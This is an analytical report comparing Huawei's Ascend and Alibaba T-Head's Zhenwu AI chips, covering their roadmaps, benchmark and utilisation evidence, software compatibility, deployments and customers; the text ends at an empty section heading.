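Huawei has a reasonable case for trying to stack its chips. It cannot buy the machines that print smaller transistors, but much of the equipment for bonding wafers lies outside US export controls, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese packaging companies have decades of experience. Phone chips are small and produce little heat, and Huawei sells tens of millions of them, so it can practise on several generations before it stacks Ascend. Global Times' *Huawei paper details major chip breakthroughs* reports that He published an updated paper in July with measured power and voltage data for the new Kirin. Once the phone is on sale, outsiders can take it apart and check the chip. Huawei says it has mass-produced 381 chips on tau principles, but these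 are weaker evidence because the Kirin is the first to use LogicFolding.

Stacking will not decide Huawei's contest with Alibaba this decade, because the first folded Ascend, which Epoch AI calls the 990 and expects in 2030, comes after every chip on either company's current roadmap. Until then, Huawei has to get most of its gains by putting more silicon in each package. On Huawei's revised roadmap, the 970 does 3.6 PFLOPS at FP8 and the 950 does 1, but the SMIC process that Epoch AI expects the 970 to use is only 20% denser. Unless Huawei finds other improvements, each 970 will need about three times as much silicon as a 950, so a wafer that supplies 24 of today's chips would supply about eight 970s. T-Head faces a similar problem with the V900, whose threefold gain over the M890 has to come from more silicon, a denser process, a better design or a smaller number format. Either of the first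 two would make T-Head more dependent on how much capacity SMIC can spare.

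## What tests of the chips and their software show

Tripling a chip's peak speed may not triple the speed of a customer's program, because the arithmetic units often wait for memory, other chips or software. Tests on real models measure the speed a chip reaches in practice. Huawei has published detailed results for Ascend and outsiders have added a few, but the only public evidence on Zhenwu is Alibaba's own claims and software notes.

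### From peak speed to useful work

A training job's utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that it achieves. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. Each token needs about six operations per active parameter, two for the prediction and four for the corrections. The calculation counts only active parameters because most large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain hundreds of specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token.

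*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for utilisation above 40% and look for faults if it is below 30%. Utilisation usually falls as a job grows. According to the guide, communication takes up 10–15% of the time with 64 processors, and arranging processors in a chain of four stages leaves them idle for another 15–25%.

Two teams can also report different utilisation for the same run if they count different operations. Attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, adds operations that the rule of six leaves out. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention accounted for 26.5% of the work for a small model on Ascend and 18.8% for a larger one on Nvidia's H100, with texts of the same length.

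Inference performance is usually measured in tokens per second per chip, but that figure means little without the speed each user gets. In SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, with the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, an H200 handles 5,534 tokens per second if each user gets 87, but only 2,497 if each user gets 153. The benchmark replays coding-agent sessions, in which most of each request comes from a cache, so these figures are not comparable with tests on fresh prompts.

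### Huawei's papers of 2025

The most detailed test of an Ascend system comes from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that serves AI models. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a supernode with 384 Ascend chips in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They call the chip the Ascend 910, but its two dies identify it as the 910C. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 256 of the chips, using 96 to read prompts and 160 to generate answers. They stored the model's numbers as 8-bit integers (INT8) because the 910C does not support 8-bit floating point (FP8).

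| System | Reading prompts, tokens/s per chip | Reading, per TFLOPS | Generating text, tokens/s per chip | Generating, per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

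The 910C was about 10% slower than the H100 at both tasks. Huawei emphasised the figures per TFLOPS (a trillion operations per second), on which the 910C was 17–18% ahead. Those figures imply a peak of about 1.5 PFLOPS for the 910C at INT8 and 2 PFLOPS for the H100 at FP8.

Dividing a chip's measured speed by its peak arithmetic speed makes sense for reading prompts, which depends mainly on arithmetic. R1 has 37 billion active parameters and needs two operations per token for each, so the 910C achieved about 28% utilisation and the H100 about 24%, not counting attention. Generating text depends more on memory bandwidth, which is 3.2 TB/s for the 910C, according to *SMC-AI* (2026), a study of atomic simulations on the same kind of chip, and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. The chips generate text at similar speeds, as their similar bandwidth would suggest. Dividing those speeds by peak arithmetic speed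 favours the 910C because its peak is lower.

Huawei took the figures for the Nvidia chips from publications by DeepSeek and the SGLang developers, who used different settings, rather than running the chips itself. The H100 served 128 requests at a time and took about 56 milliseconds per token, while the 910C served 96 and took 49. According to Tom's Hardware, a Huawei scientist said the company published the paper "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem". That gave Huawei a reason to choose a favourable measure, but the paper also includes the raw speeds, which favour Nvidia in most rows.

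The paper is more useful as a source on the 910C alone. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second per chip. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, it rose to 2,733. The INT8 version of the model scored close to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks, for example 90.8% against 91.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

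#### Training on 6,000 chips

A month earlier, Huawei's Pangu team had reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) on training a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. About 6,000 Ascend chips reached 30.0% utilisation and processed 1.46 million tokens per second, up from 18.9% and 0.61 million on about 4,000 chips. Throughput per chip rose from roughly 150 to 240 tokens per second. Most of the improvement came from overlapping communication with computation, saving memory and spreading work more evenly among the experts.

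The team also fitted the model to the chip by simulating about 10,000 possible designs on the Ascend 910B and choosing one with 61 layers. In the simulation, an otherwise identical design with 66 layers trained about an eighth more slowly. A customer who brings an existing model to Ascend cannot change its design this way, and may get less than 30%.

The 30% figure is hard for outsiders to check. By the rule of six, 240 tokens per second take about 57 TFLOPS, which is 19% of the 295 TFLOPS that *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists for the 910B. The total would reach 30% only if attention made up more than a third of the computation. This is plausible, since the Pangu team used a type of attention that saves memory but requires extra computation.

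Utilisation also does not show how slow the chips were. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters, puts training at 2.664 million H800 hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. Each H800 therefore did the work of roughly six Ascends. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek did much of its training in FP8, which the 910B cannot use, and the two teams may have trained on texts of different lengths. Still, Huawei showed that a large model can be trained on Ascend, though it takes many more chips.

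### Tests from 2026

There is a detailed trace of the Ascend 950 but no independent speed test. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) examines the trace, a recording from Huawei that shows which parts of the chip work at each moment as a 950DT system runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4. Huawei had arranged for one group of experts to finish all its work while another was still computing, and had moved small planning tasks to a processor on the chip instead of sending them back to the server.

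Shan and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, said they had speed measurements for Huawei's chips and would publish a comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 on the same benchmark, but the June article doesn't include one. Huawei released its own figures, but it timed each step of generation instead of each token. The model predicts extra tokens at each step and keeps the correct ones, so users have to multiply by the number they expect to keep. Shan and colleagues considered this an elegant solution because that number varies with the task.

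Other work suggests that current software leaves some of the older chip's speed unused. In *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for improving kernels (small programs that each carry out one step of a model), the best optimised version of one kernel ran 3.29 times as fast on a 910C as the original. Another kernel, which chooses the experts for each token, gained only 17%. Even the larger gain would speed up a whole model by less than 4% if the kernel took 5% of the running time.

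HiFloat4, a newer number format from Huawei, may save power, but the saving remains untested. Four-bit numbers are so coarse that groups of them share a scaling factor. HiFloat4 uses groups of 64, the number of values an Ascend arithmetic unit processes at once, while Nvidia's format uses groups of 16. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the larger groups save about 10% of power, but the researchers measured neither power nor speed.

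### The M890 and Nvidia's H20

No independent speed test of any Zhenwu chip appears to be public. In the best-known comparison, Mujtaba reported in May that the M890 is three times as fast as both Nvidia's H20 and the 810E. Most other reports compare it only with the 810E. Since the 810E was reportedly about as good as the H20, someone may have inferred the H20 comparison from the 810E one.

Even if Alibaba did measure the M890 against the H20, the result would mean little without the workload, number format and response time. The H20 is also an unusual baseline, because Nvidia cut its computing speed for the Chinese market but left it with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. As a result, it is slow at reading prompts but good at generating text.

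Alibaba has not published the M890's memory bandwidth. If the chip has six stacks of standard HBM3, its bandwidth is at most about 4.9 TB/s, 1.2 times the H20's. The M890 could then process a prompt three times as fast as an H20 but generate an answer for a single user only 20% faster. Both speeds matter for AI agents, which Alibaba says the chip is for.

Counterpoint Research, quoted by ServerNews, concluded that the M890 is not a real competitor to the H200 in raw speed but is a worthy replacement for it in China. That seems fair if "replacement" means a chip that customers can get, though Counterpoint did not base its judgement on a published test.

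Alibaba's software notes come closest to measurements. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note* for an early version of the 810E's software reports 27.69% more throughput with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models than the previous version, and 29.99% less time per token. It doesn't give tokens per second, so the gain could mean the new version was fast or the old one was slow.

### Why CUDA programs do not simply run

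Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that breaks a model into operations such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch calls a kernel for each operation, and on Nvidia's chips those kernels come from CUDA. They are compiled into instructions for Nvidia's chips, so Ascend and Zhenwu chips can't run them. A new chip therefore needs its own kernel for every operation, its own library for exchanging data between chips, and a connection from PyTorch to both.

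If a model uses only common operations, the developer may have to change very little. Kernels that developers write by hand in CUDA to make a new model fast are harder to move, because they depend on how Nvidia's chips divide work and store data. The newest models tend to need the most of these kernels.

#### Huawei's CANN

Huawei built its own software system, CANN, which supplies the kernels, a compiler and a communication library. An add-on called torch_npu connects it to PyTorch. Developers have to rewrite custom CUDA kernels for Ascend chips, which have separate cores for matrix arithmetic and for simpler operations. Each kind of core runs its own code, so developers must divide the work between them and synchronize them.

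In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026), a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes running two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Each device had 64 GB of memory, which is consistent with either a 910B or one die of a 910C. One version graded the answers of other AI models, and the other interpreted images.

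Yu needed twelve patches to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, before both worked. Some faults crashed the program on the first real request, after it had seemed to start normally. A worse one corrupted the model's calculations without an error message when Yu split the model between two groups of chips. Yu also turned off several features meant to increase speed, and added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash.

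Both versions eventually gave correct results, but the grading service was fastest with about four streams of requests and slowed sharply with six. Yu attributes this to Huawei's software and warns that the measurements were rough. They come from one server and from models chosen to strain the system, so simpler models should cause less trouble.

Huawei's engineers did much better with the same family of models. Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software worked well with V4 on the day of its release in April 2026. A year earlier, only Nvidia's had been ready for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek had designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, which must have helped. Yu had trouble with V4 Flash more than two months after the release, which suggests that Huawei can make a chosen configuration work well, but customers who use a different one still have a lot to fix.

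#### T-Head's route through CUDA

T-Head has tried to let customers keep their CUDA code. According to Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* for the 810E, which seem to date from around mid-2025, T-Head's compiler turns CUDA source code into instructions for the Zhenwu chip, and a software layer redirects calls from Nvidia's libraries to T-Head's own. The source code can stay largely the same, but developers must recompile it because CUDA programs that have already been compiled will not run.

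The compatibility is incomplete. T-Head's compiler rejects code in which one kernel launches another, and most code that uses Nvidia's special functions for images. It also skips PTX, the intermediate language that Nvidia's compiler produces, so developers must adapt any tool that expects PTX files. Many hand-written matrix instructions work but may run slowly. If speed matters, Alibaba advises developers to rewrite the affected kernels for Zhenwu, which is the same sort of work that Huawei's customers face.

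Alibaba published the results of running other developers' test suites on its chip:

| Software | Version | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Core, for training | 0.8.0 | 99.7% |
| PyTorch | 2.5.1 | 98.7% |
| vLLM, for serving | 0.7.3 | 90.6% |
| SGLang, for serving | 0.4.3 | 85.4% |
| TensorFlow, a rival to PyTorch | 2.12 | 81.3% |

Nvidia's A800 passed only 85.3% of the SGLang tests, so T-Head is probably not to blame for many of the failures behind its own low score. Alibaba gives no Nvidia score for the other tests. All of these tests check whether small pieces of a program give the right answer, so a chip could pass them all and still run slowly.

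The notes also list problems similar to Yu's, including wrong answers from one way of calling SGLang and random hangs when several servers worked together. Memory was another problem. A 16-card server has 1,536 GB, and R1's parameters take up 1,342 GB at 16 bits each, which leaves less than 200 GB for users' conversations, so Alibaba recommended an 8-bit version instead.

In theory, T-Head's chips are easier to move to than Huawei's. But T-Head has to keep up with every change Nvidia makes to CUDA, and no outsider has published a study like Yu's of how well it does this.

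#### Opening the code, and how long a port takes

Huawei began releasing CANN's source code in August 2025. *From Single Cards to Full Systems* (Chen, 2026) reported that T-Head followed on 18 July 2026 with SAIL, its software for Zhenwu, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Open code lets customers find and repair faults themselves and lets outside developers add support for new models, but it does not make either task easy. In a study published almost a year after Huawei began opening CANN, Yu still found faults inside CANN's compiled kernels practically impossible to trace.

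T-Head says developers can adapt SAIL to mainstream AI frameworks such as PyTorch in less than seven days, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC*. Adapting a company's own model with its own kernels could take much longer. Yu counted patches but not working days, and Huawei has not said how long it spent preparing for V4.

The American company AMD offers a better-documented case. When V4 Pro was released, AMD's MI355X chip gave each user only one or two tokens per second. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in about a month, mainly by replacing generic code with proper kernels. Early tests can therefore greatly understate a chip's speed. If a large and experienced team needs weeks for one important model, seven days is probably optimistic for anything unusual.

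### Many weaker chips instead of a few strong ones

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 delivers 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Each Nvidia processor is about 3.2 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, but Huawei's system uses 5.3 times as many chips (384 versus 72).

Using many weaker chips works best for mixture-of-experts models. When the experts are spread across many chips, each chip reads fewer parameters from memory and can serve more users, but the chips must exchange tokens at every layer. Zuo and colleagues put one expert on each of 320 dies. They also tried splitting requests into two groups, so that the chips could compute for one group while communicating for the other. This raised generation speed by only 6–9%, compared with the 35% that SGLang's developers had reported on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the supernode's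 fast links, which left less waiting time to save.

Tests on Nvidia's hardware support the principle. Shan and colleagues got up to five times the throughput from a GB200 system as from B200 chips, which are from the same generation but are connected in groups of eight. But Nvidia can also combine large groups with strong chips.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 uses about four times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system, which delivers 2.3 times as much performance per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the efficiency gap at 2.6 times in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, but argue that China has plenty of power.

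The network also uses a lot of power. Patel and colleagues count 14 optical transceivers per chip in the CloudMatrix384, or about 5,400 in all, whereas Nvidia uses copper cables inside its rack. Huawei's figures for the later Atlas 960E imply that replacing an ordinary optical transceiver saves about 11 watts, so those in a CloudMatrix384 probably draw at least 60 kilowatts in total.

The most serious drawback of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 may be how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it needs. China can build more power stations, but HBM is the part it finds hardest to get. With 128 GB per chip in 16 GB stacks, a CloudMatrix384 needs 3,072 stacks, while the GB200 system needs 576 larger ones. Huawei's system therefore uses 5.3 times as many stacks to deliver 1.7 times the computing power.

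T-Head also argues for whole systems over single chips, and has begun renting out supernodes through Alibaba's cloud (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*). So far its systems are much smaller. The 64 M890s it can link at full bandwidth would deliver about 38 PFLOPS, at 0.6 PFLOPS each, which is an eighth of a CloudMatrix384's output and about a fifth of that of Nvidia's system. Linking a thousand V900s would change that, but until then Huawei benefits much more from this argument than T-Head does.

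### Whether public tests can compare the two

*HAPMoE* (2026) compares the Ascend 910B with Nvidia's H800 and AMD's MI300X by training the same models at the same precision on each. *MixServe* (2026) tests the 910B and Nvidia's H20, but with different serving software on each, so its results are better evidence about the software than about the chips. Neither study includes a Zhenwu chip.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a table that Chinese state television showed in September 2025. According to the Chinese trade site eefocus, it listed T-Head's PPU, now called the 810E, beside Huawei's 910B and two Nvidia chips, and the PPU was ahead of the 910B in memory and interconnect. The table gave specifications rather than test results, and the 910B was already Huawei's older chip.

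A single score per chip is also not enough to compare them. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) rates the C500, a chip from the Chinese company MetaX, at 0.68 of an H100 on internal benchmarks that cannot be reproduced from published specifications. But only four C500s can be fully linked, so the rating for eight could be anywhere from 2.58 to 5.17, compared with 7.60 for eight H100s. Measuring power is also difficult. In *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a test of accelerators from several vendors, the interval between power readings ranged from a millisecond to ten minutes.

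Public tests show that Huawei's Ascend 910C can come close to an H100 at inference when Huawei's engineers tune it, and that other users may struggle to get the same result. Tests of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips show that a good deal of CUDA code runs on them, but not how fast. These results are not enough to rank Ascend against Zhenwu. A fair comparison would run the same model on both companies' chips, with the same prompts and response time, and report power as well as speed. An outside customer could do this now, because Alibaba has rented out M890 servers since May.

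## Who uses the chips, and for what

Most organisations that use Zhenwu chips rent them through Alibaba's cloud. Huawei also rents out its chips, but it sells many in complete systems for customers' own data centres. The two companies' customer figures therefore measure different things, and neither shows how many chips each customer uses.

### T-Head's customers

By February 2026 Alibaba Cloud had several clusters of 10,000 Zhenwu chips, which served more than 400 clients, according to Ma's sources. The sources said these clients included the power grid operator State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the electric carmaker XPeng and the social network Sina Weibo, but didn't say how many chips each used or for what. Alibaba has invested in both XPeng and Weibo, so their use of Zhenwu is weaker evidence that outsiders choose the chip on its merits.

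The clearest case outside Alibaba's own data centres is in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, where Alibaba and the state-owned China Telecom launched a data centre with 10,000 Zhenwu chips in April 2026. China Telecom owns and runs it, according to Macao News' *China Telecom and Alibaba launch major AI data centre in Guangdong*, and the partners expect customers in fields such as healthcare and advanced materials. They plan to expand it to 100,000 chips, though The News International's *Alibaba launches data center with 10,000 chips* gives no date. The first 10,000 are presumably 810Es, since the M890 came out a month later.

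Alibaba Cloud said the 10,000 chips could work as a single system and train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba и China Telecom запустили ИИ-кластер на базе 10 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей Zhenwu*, but neither partner appears to have named a model trained there. Alibaba Cloud also advertised a delay of four milliseconds. Chips in a training cluster normally exchange data in microseconds, so the figure probably refers to the connection between the data centre and its customers.

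In May, Alibaba still put its chip customer count at over 400. On a call with analysts in August, chief executive Eddie Wu gave a figure of more than 650 as of early that month, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba repeated that figure in September. Its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) says these are external customers in over 20 industries who use the chips through Alibaba Cloud. Wu said the chips "have served" them, so the count may include former customers.

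Alibaba (2026) attributed all 650 customers to the M890 in a web summary published on the same day as the results. In the formal announcement, it attributed them to the whole Zhenwu series, which is more believable because the M890 had been out for only three months.

In May Alibaba Cloud said that over 60% of the computing capacity of T-Head's chips was serving external customers. This can be consistent with Omdia's view that T-Head had benefited from huge internal demand, because Alibaba's cloud business takes the chips from T-Head internally and then rents them to outsiders.

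The 60% may also include companies that never chose a Zhenwu chip. Alibaba said in a June filing that T-Head's chips also supply its model service, where customers pay to use finished AI models. A company that sends questions to Qwen through this service could count as an external user without knowing which chip produced the answers.

### Where Huawei's chips are

Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes and that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each 910C supernode had the full 384 chips, 1,000 of them would contain 384,000 chips, almost 60% of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2025. The claim is therefore plausible, but some of the systems may be smaller. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates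 Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) calls the commercial use of the 950 supernodes large-scale but doesn't name a customer or give a number.

A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910C chips opened in Shenzhen in late March 2026. ServerNews, citing a local newspaper, reports that nearly 50 organisations signed framework agreements to use it, and that customers had reserved 92% of the combined capacity of this cluster and an older one.

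Huawei is also preparing a building in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerator cards. Epoch AI expects it to contain the Ascend 950DT, judging by when the building should open.

#### DeepSeek's 160,000 chips

The largest reported order comes from DeepSeek. Bloomberg first reported it in early September 2026, citing people familiar with the plan, and other outlets repeated it. Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) also describes it as a plan.

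DeepSeek has not confirmed its reported order of Huawei chips for a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The article says the site would have a capacity of about one gigawatt and be partly running from late 2027 or early 2028. It also says that neither the number of chips nor the model has been disclosed, perhaps because it drew on an earlier Bloomberg report. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* puts the order at 160,000 chips, which it says would fill only part of the planned capacity.

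Huawei may struggle to fill DeepSeek's order. Bloomberg's sources expected it to make 950DTs in the low hundreds of thousands in 2026 and said the order could take more than a year, according to 黃, in *彭博︰DeepSeek擬部署逾16萬顆華為AI晶片*. If a year's supply of Chinese memory covers 200,000 to 300,000 of these chips, as in the worked example above, DeepSeek would take 53% to 80% of them. Huawei also plans to have the faster 960DT ready long before the data centre opens, so DeepSeek may end up with a different mix.

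The table lists the largest deployments with a known place or owner, and Huawei's total for the 910C.

| Deployment | Date | Chips | Task | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud's own clusters | February 2026 | Several clusters of 10,000 Zhenwu | Cloud rental | In use | Ma |
| Shenzhen | March 2026 | 10,000 Ascend 910C | Cloud rental | 92% reserved, including an older cluster | ServerNews |
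| China Telecom, Shaoguan | April 2026 | 10,000 Zhenwu | Training and inference | Open | Macao News |
| Huawei's 910C supernodes | September 2026 | More than 1,000 supernodes | Unpublished | Deployed | TechNode |
| Huawei, Horinger | Unpublished | Room for 100,000 Ascend 950 | Unpublished | Planned | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | Late 2027 or early 2028 | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DT | Inference | Planned | Mint |

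### Which models the chips have trained

Companies often say that a chip "supports" a model, which can mean that the chip did all of the training, did some of it, or only runs the finished model for users. Most of these claims about Zhenwu and Ascend refer only to running the finished model, which is much easier than training it.

#### Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3

Zhang reported in September that M890 supernodes had "supported" Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the StatementDog transcript of the August call, Wu said that the supernodes could efficiently run inference for models with over two trillion parameters and were already running both models for outside customers. He did not say that the supernodes had been used to train either model.

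The dates also make it unlikely that Alibaba fully trained Qwen3.8-Max on M890 supernodes. It released the model in August, when the supernodes had only "recently" become available at commercial scale. Wu suggested an even later start at the Apsara conference in September, when he said that Alibaba Cloud would begin bringing its supernodes online at commercial scale that quarter, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026).

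One M890 supernode can serve Qwen3.8-Max but doesn't have enough memory to train it. The model's parameters fit on 17 M890s when stored in FP8. Training needs far more memory because the software also stores a correction for each parameter, a more precise copy of it, and a running record of past corrections. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 38 terabytes for this model. A supernode with 128 M890s has 18 terabytes, so Alibaba would need at least three to hold all of this, and many more to finish training in a reasonable time.

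Alibaba may still have used M890s for part of the work, such as fine-tuning. In May it advertised the 128-chip server for large-scale training and for running agents.

#### Models on Ascend

DeepSeek's V4 is the best-known model associated with Ascend, and the evidence is again about serving. According to index.vn's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips drive domestic AI expansion*, DeepSeek said V4-Pro's price could fall considerably once Huawei delivered the Ascend 950 in large numbers. That makes sense if DeepSeek needs the chips to answer users' requests. 黃 reports that DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips for training but still relies mainly on Nvidia's. DeepSeek does not currently plan to train on the 950DT, although Huawei designed that chip partly for training.

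Better evidence of full training comes from Pangu Ultra MoE, a model Huawei tailored to its Ascend chips and trained on about 6,000 of them. Meituan, a food delivery company that doesn't sell AI chips, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. But Outlook Business doesn't name the chipmaker, so the result can't be credited to either Huawei or T-Head.

#### The next Qwen

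Wu made his strongest claim about training on 19 November 2026. He told analysts that Alibaba was using its own chips to train the next generation of Qwen, and that he expected the chips to fully support its largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). The training is still under way, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, although the article's headline suggests that it is finished.

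It is unclear which model Wu meant. Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max three days earlier, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). That would make the next generation Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5, which Alibaba expects to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But Wu may have meant Qwen 4, which Alibaba had described in September as its next model. In that case, T-Head's chips helped train a model that people can already use.

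Wu also did not say how much of the training is done on T-Head's chips. If the chips will fully support the largest training runs by early 2027, they presumably don't yet. Alibaba could have started by using them for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and the software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing in that stage goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Wu's statement would still be true if Alibaba ran that inference on M890s and kept the first and usually largest stage of training on Nvidia's chips.

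By a rough calculation, 10,000 M890s would take about 116 days to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The same number of 810Es would need roughly a year or more. The calculation assumes six operations per parameter per token, or 18 trillion trillion in total. It also assumes that each M890 does 0.6 PFLOPS and reaches 30% utilisation, the rate Huawei reported for Pangu.

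A model with four times as many active parameters would take about 15 months to train on 10,000 M890s, which is too slow to be useful. It would take about five months on 10,000 V900s if they really are three times as fast. This may be why Wu linked the largest runs to the quarter when the V900 is due. These estimates assume that T-Head's chips achieve the same utilisation as Huawei's did, but T-Head has published no figure to support that.

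### Alibaba as a customer of Huawei

Alibaba may also become one of Huawei's larger customers. In March 2026 unnamed sources said that Alibaba and ByteDance planned to order Huawei's latest chip after it did well in customer tests, according to Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026). Capacity doesn't name the chip but describes it as an inference chip with a target of 750,000 units in 2026, which fits the 950PR.

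There is little public evidence of what came of these plans, and neither company appears to have confirmed an order, quantity or delivery. Supplies of the 950PR were still small in September, so the two companies are unlikely to have received many by then. It is safer to describe these as planned orders than as purchases.

Wu's statements in November suggest that Alibaba is still interested. According to Yicai Global, he said that T-Head's best chips would go first to developing Alibaba's own models and to its closest partners, and that Alibaba would buy more kinds of chips for inference, including from other Chinese producers. He didn't name Huawei, but the 950PR is an obvious candidate. Alibaba's cloud already has software for managing clusters of different kinds of chips, so adding Ascends should be easier for it than for a company that has used only Nvidia's.

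If the orders go through, Huawei will gain revenue from Alibaba, which is trying to catch it, and practice at adapting its software to a demanding customer. The orders mean that T-Head cannot yet meet even its own parent's demand. They don't mean that Alibaba considers Zhenwu inferior, since it also applied to buy some 950,000 Nvidia accelerators and seems to want nearly any capable chip it can get.

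### Whether cloud rivals refuse to buy

A cloud company that buys Zhenwu chips pays a competitor and reveals how fast its own business is growing. It also risks being served last when chips are scarce, a reasonable fear given Wu's promise to serve Alibaba and its closest partners first. By this argument, T-Head can never match Huawei's sales because some of the biggest potential buyers will avoid its chips.

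The customer list partly supports the argument. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all run clouds, and none of them is among T-Head's named users. Baidu has its own chip company, Kunlunxin, so it may have little need for another supplier. But Alibaba has named only a few of its 650 customers, so a company missing from the list may still be a customer.

China Telecom is a counterexample. It has a large cloud business of its own, yet it owns the data centre in Shaoguan with 10,000 Zhenwu chips. As a state-owned company, it may care more about Beijing's wish for Chinese chips than about competition with Alibaba. Moonshot, whose models compete with Qwen, serves Kimi K3 on M890s, but it is a less convincing counterexample because Alibaba is one of its investors.

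Huawei is a better test of whether rivalry deters buyers, because it also runs a cloud. Rivalry could explain why private companies largely avoided its earlier Ascends, but Capacity links the change in 2026 to improved performance and compatibility with Nvidia's software. Huawei was still a cloud rival when Alibaba and ByteDance made their plans, so rivalry alone did not deter them, at least once Nvidia's best chips had become hard to get.

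ByteDance or Tencent could reasonably buy chips from Huawei but refuse to buy from T-Head, because Alibaba's cloud is a more dangerous competitor than Huawei's. Huawei Cloud's external revenue fell by 3.5% in 2025 to 32.2 billion yuan, according to Omdia figures in CIW's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate* (2026). Alibaba reported 12.4 billion yuan of AI-related revenue for the June quarter of 2026 and said this was 35% of its external cloud revenue, which implies a total of about 35 billion. If the two companies' figures cover similar services, Alibaba earned more from outside cloud customers in that quarter than Huawei did in all of 2025.

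T-Head probably loses some sales because of rivalry, but supply seems to matter more for now. Wu says demand for computing exceeds what Alibaba can provide, so T-Head would have few chips to spare for ByteDance even if ByteDance wanted them. The effect of rivalry will be easier to judge when Chinese chips are less scarce and buyers can be selective.

### How much frontier training still uses Nvidia

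Most training of China's best models probably still runs on Nvidia chips, but no reliable public percentage seems to exist. According to Li's July headline, Nvidia still ruled frontier training even though Chinese chips had passed half of the market. DeepSeek's continued reliance on Nvidia fits that view, as does Wu's expectation that Alibaba's own chips will fully support its largest runs only in 2027. Pangu and Meituan's model are exceptions, and there may be others whose developers have not said which chips they used.

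Nvidia's share of the computing that Chinese developers can use for training is likely well above its 34% share of shipments in early 2026. IDC counts new cards shipped to China, but companies still use cards they bought years ago. In November 2025 Wu said that graphics processors from companies like Nvidia were running at full capacity, including some three to five years old, Sun (2025) reported. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which IDC's count leaves out.

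### What a customer list leaves out

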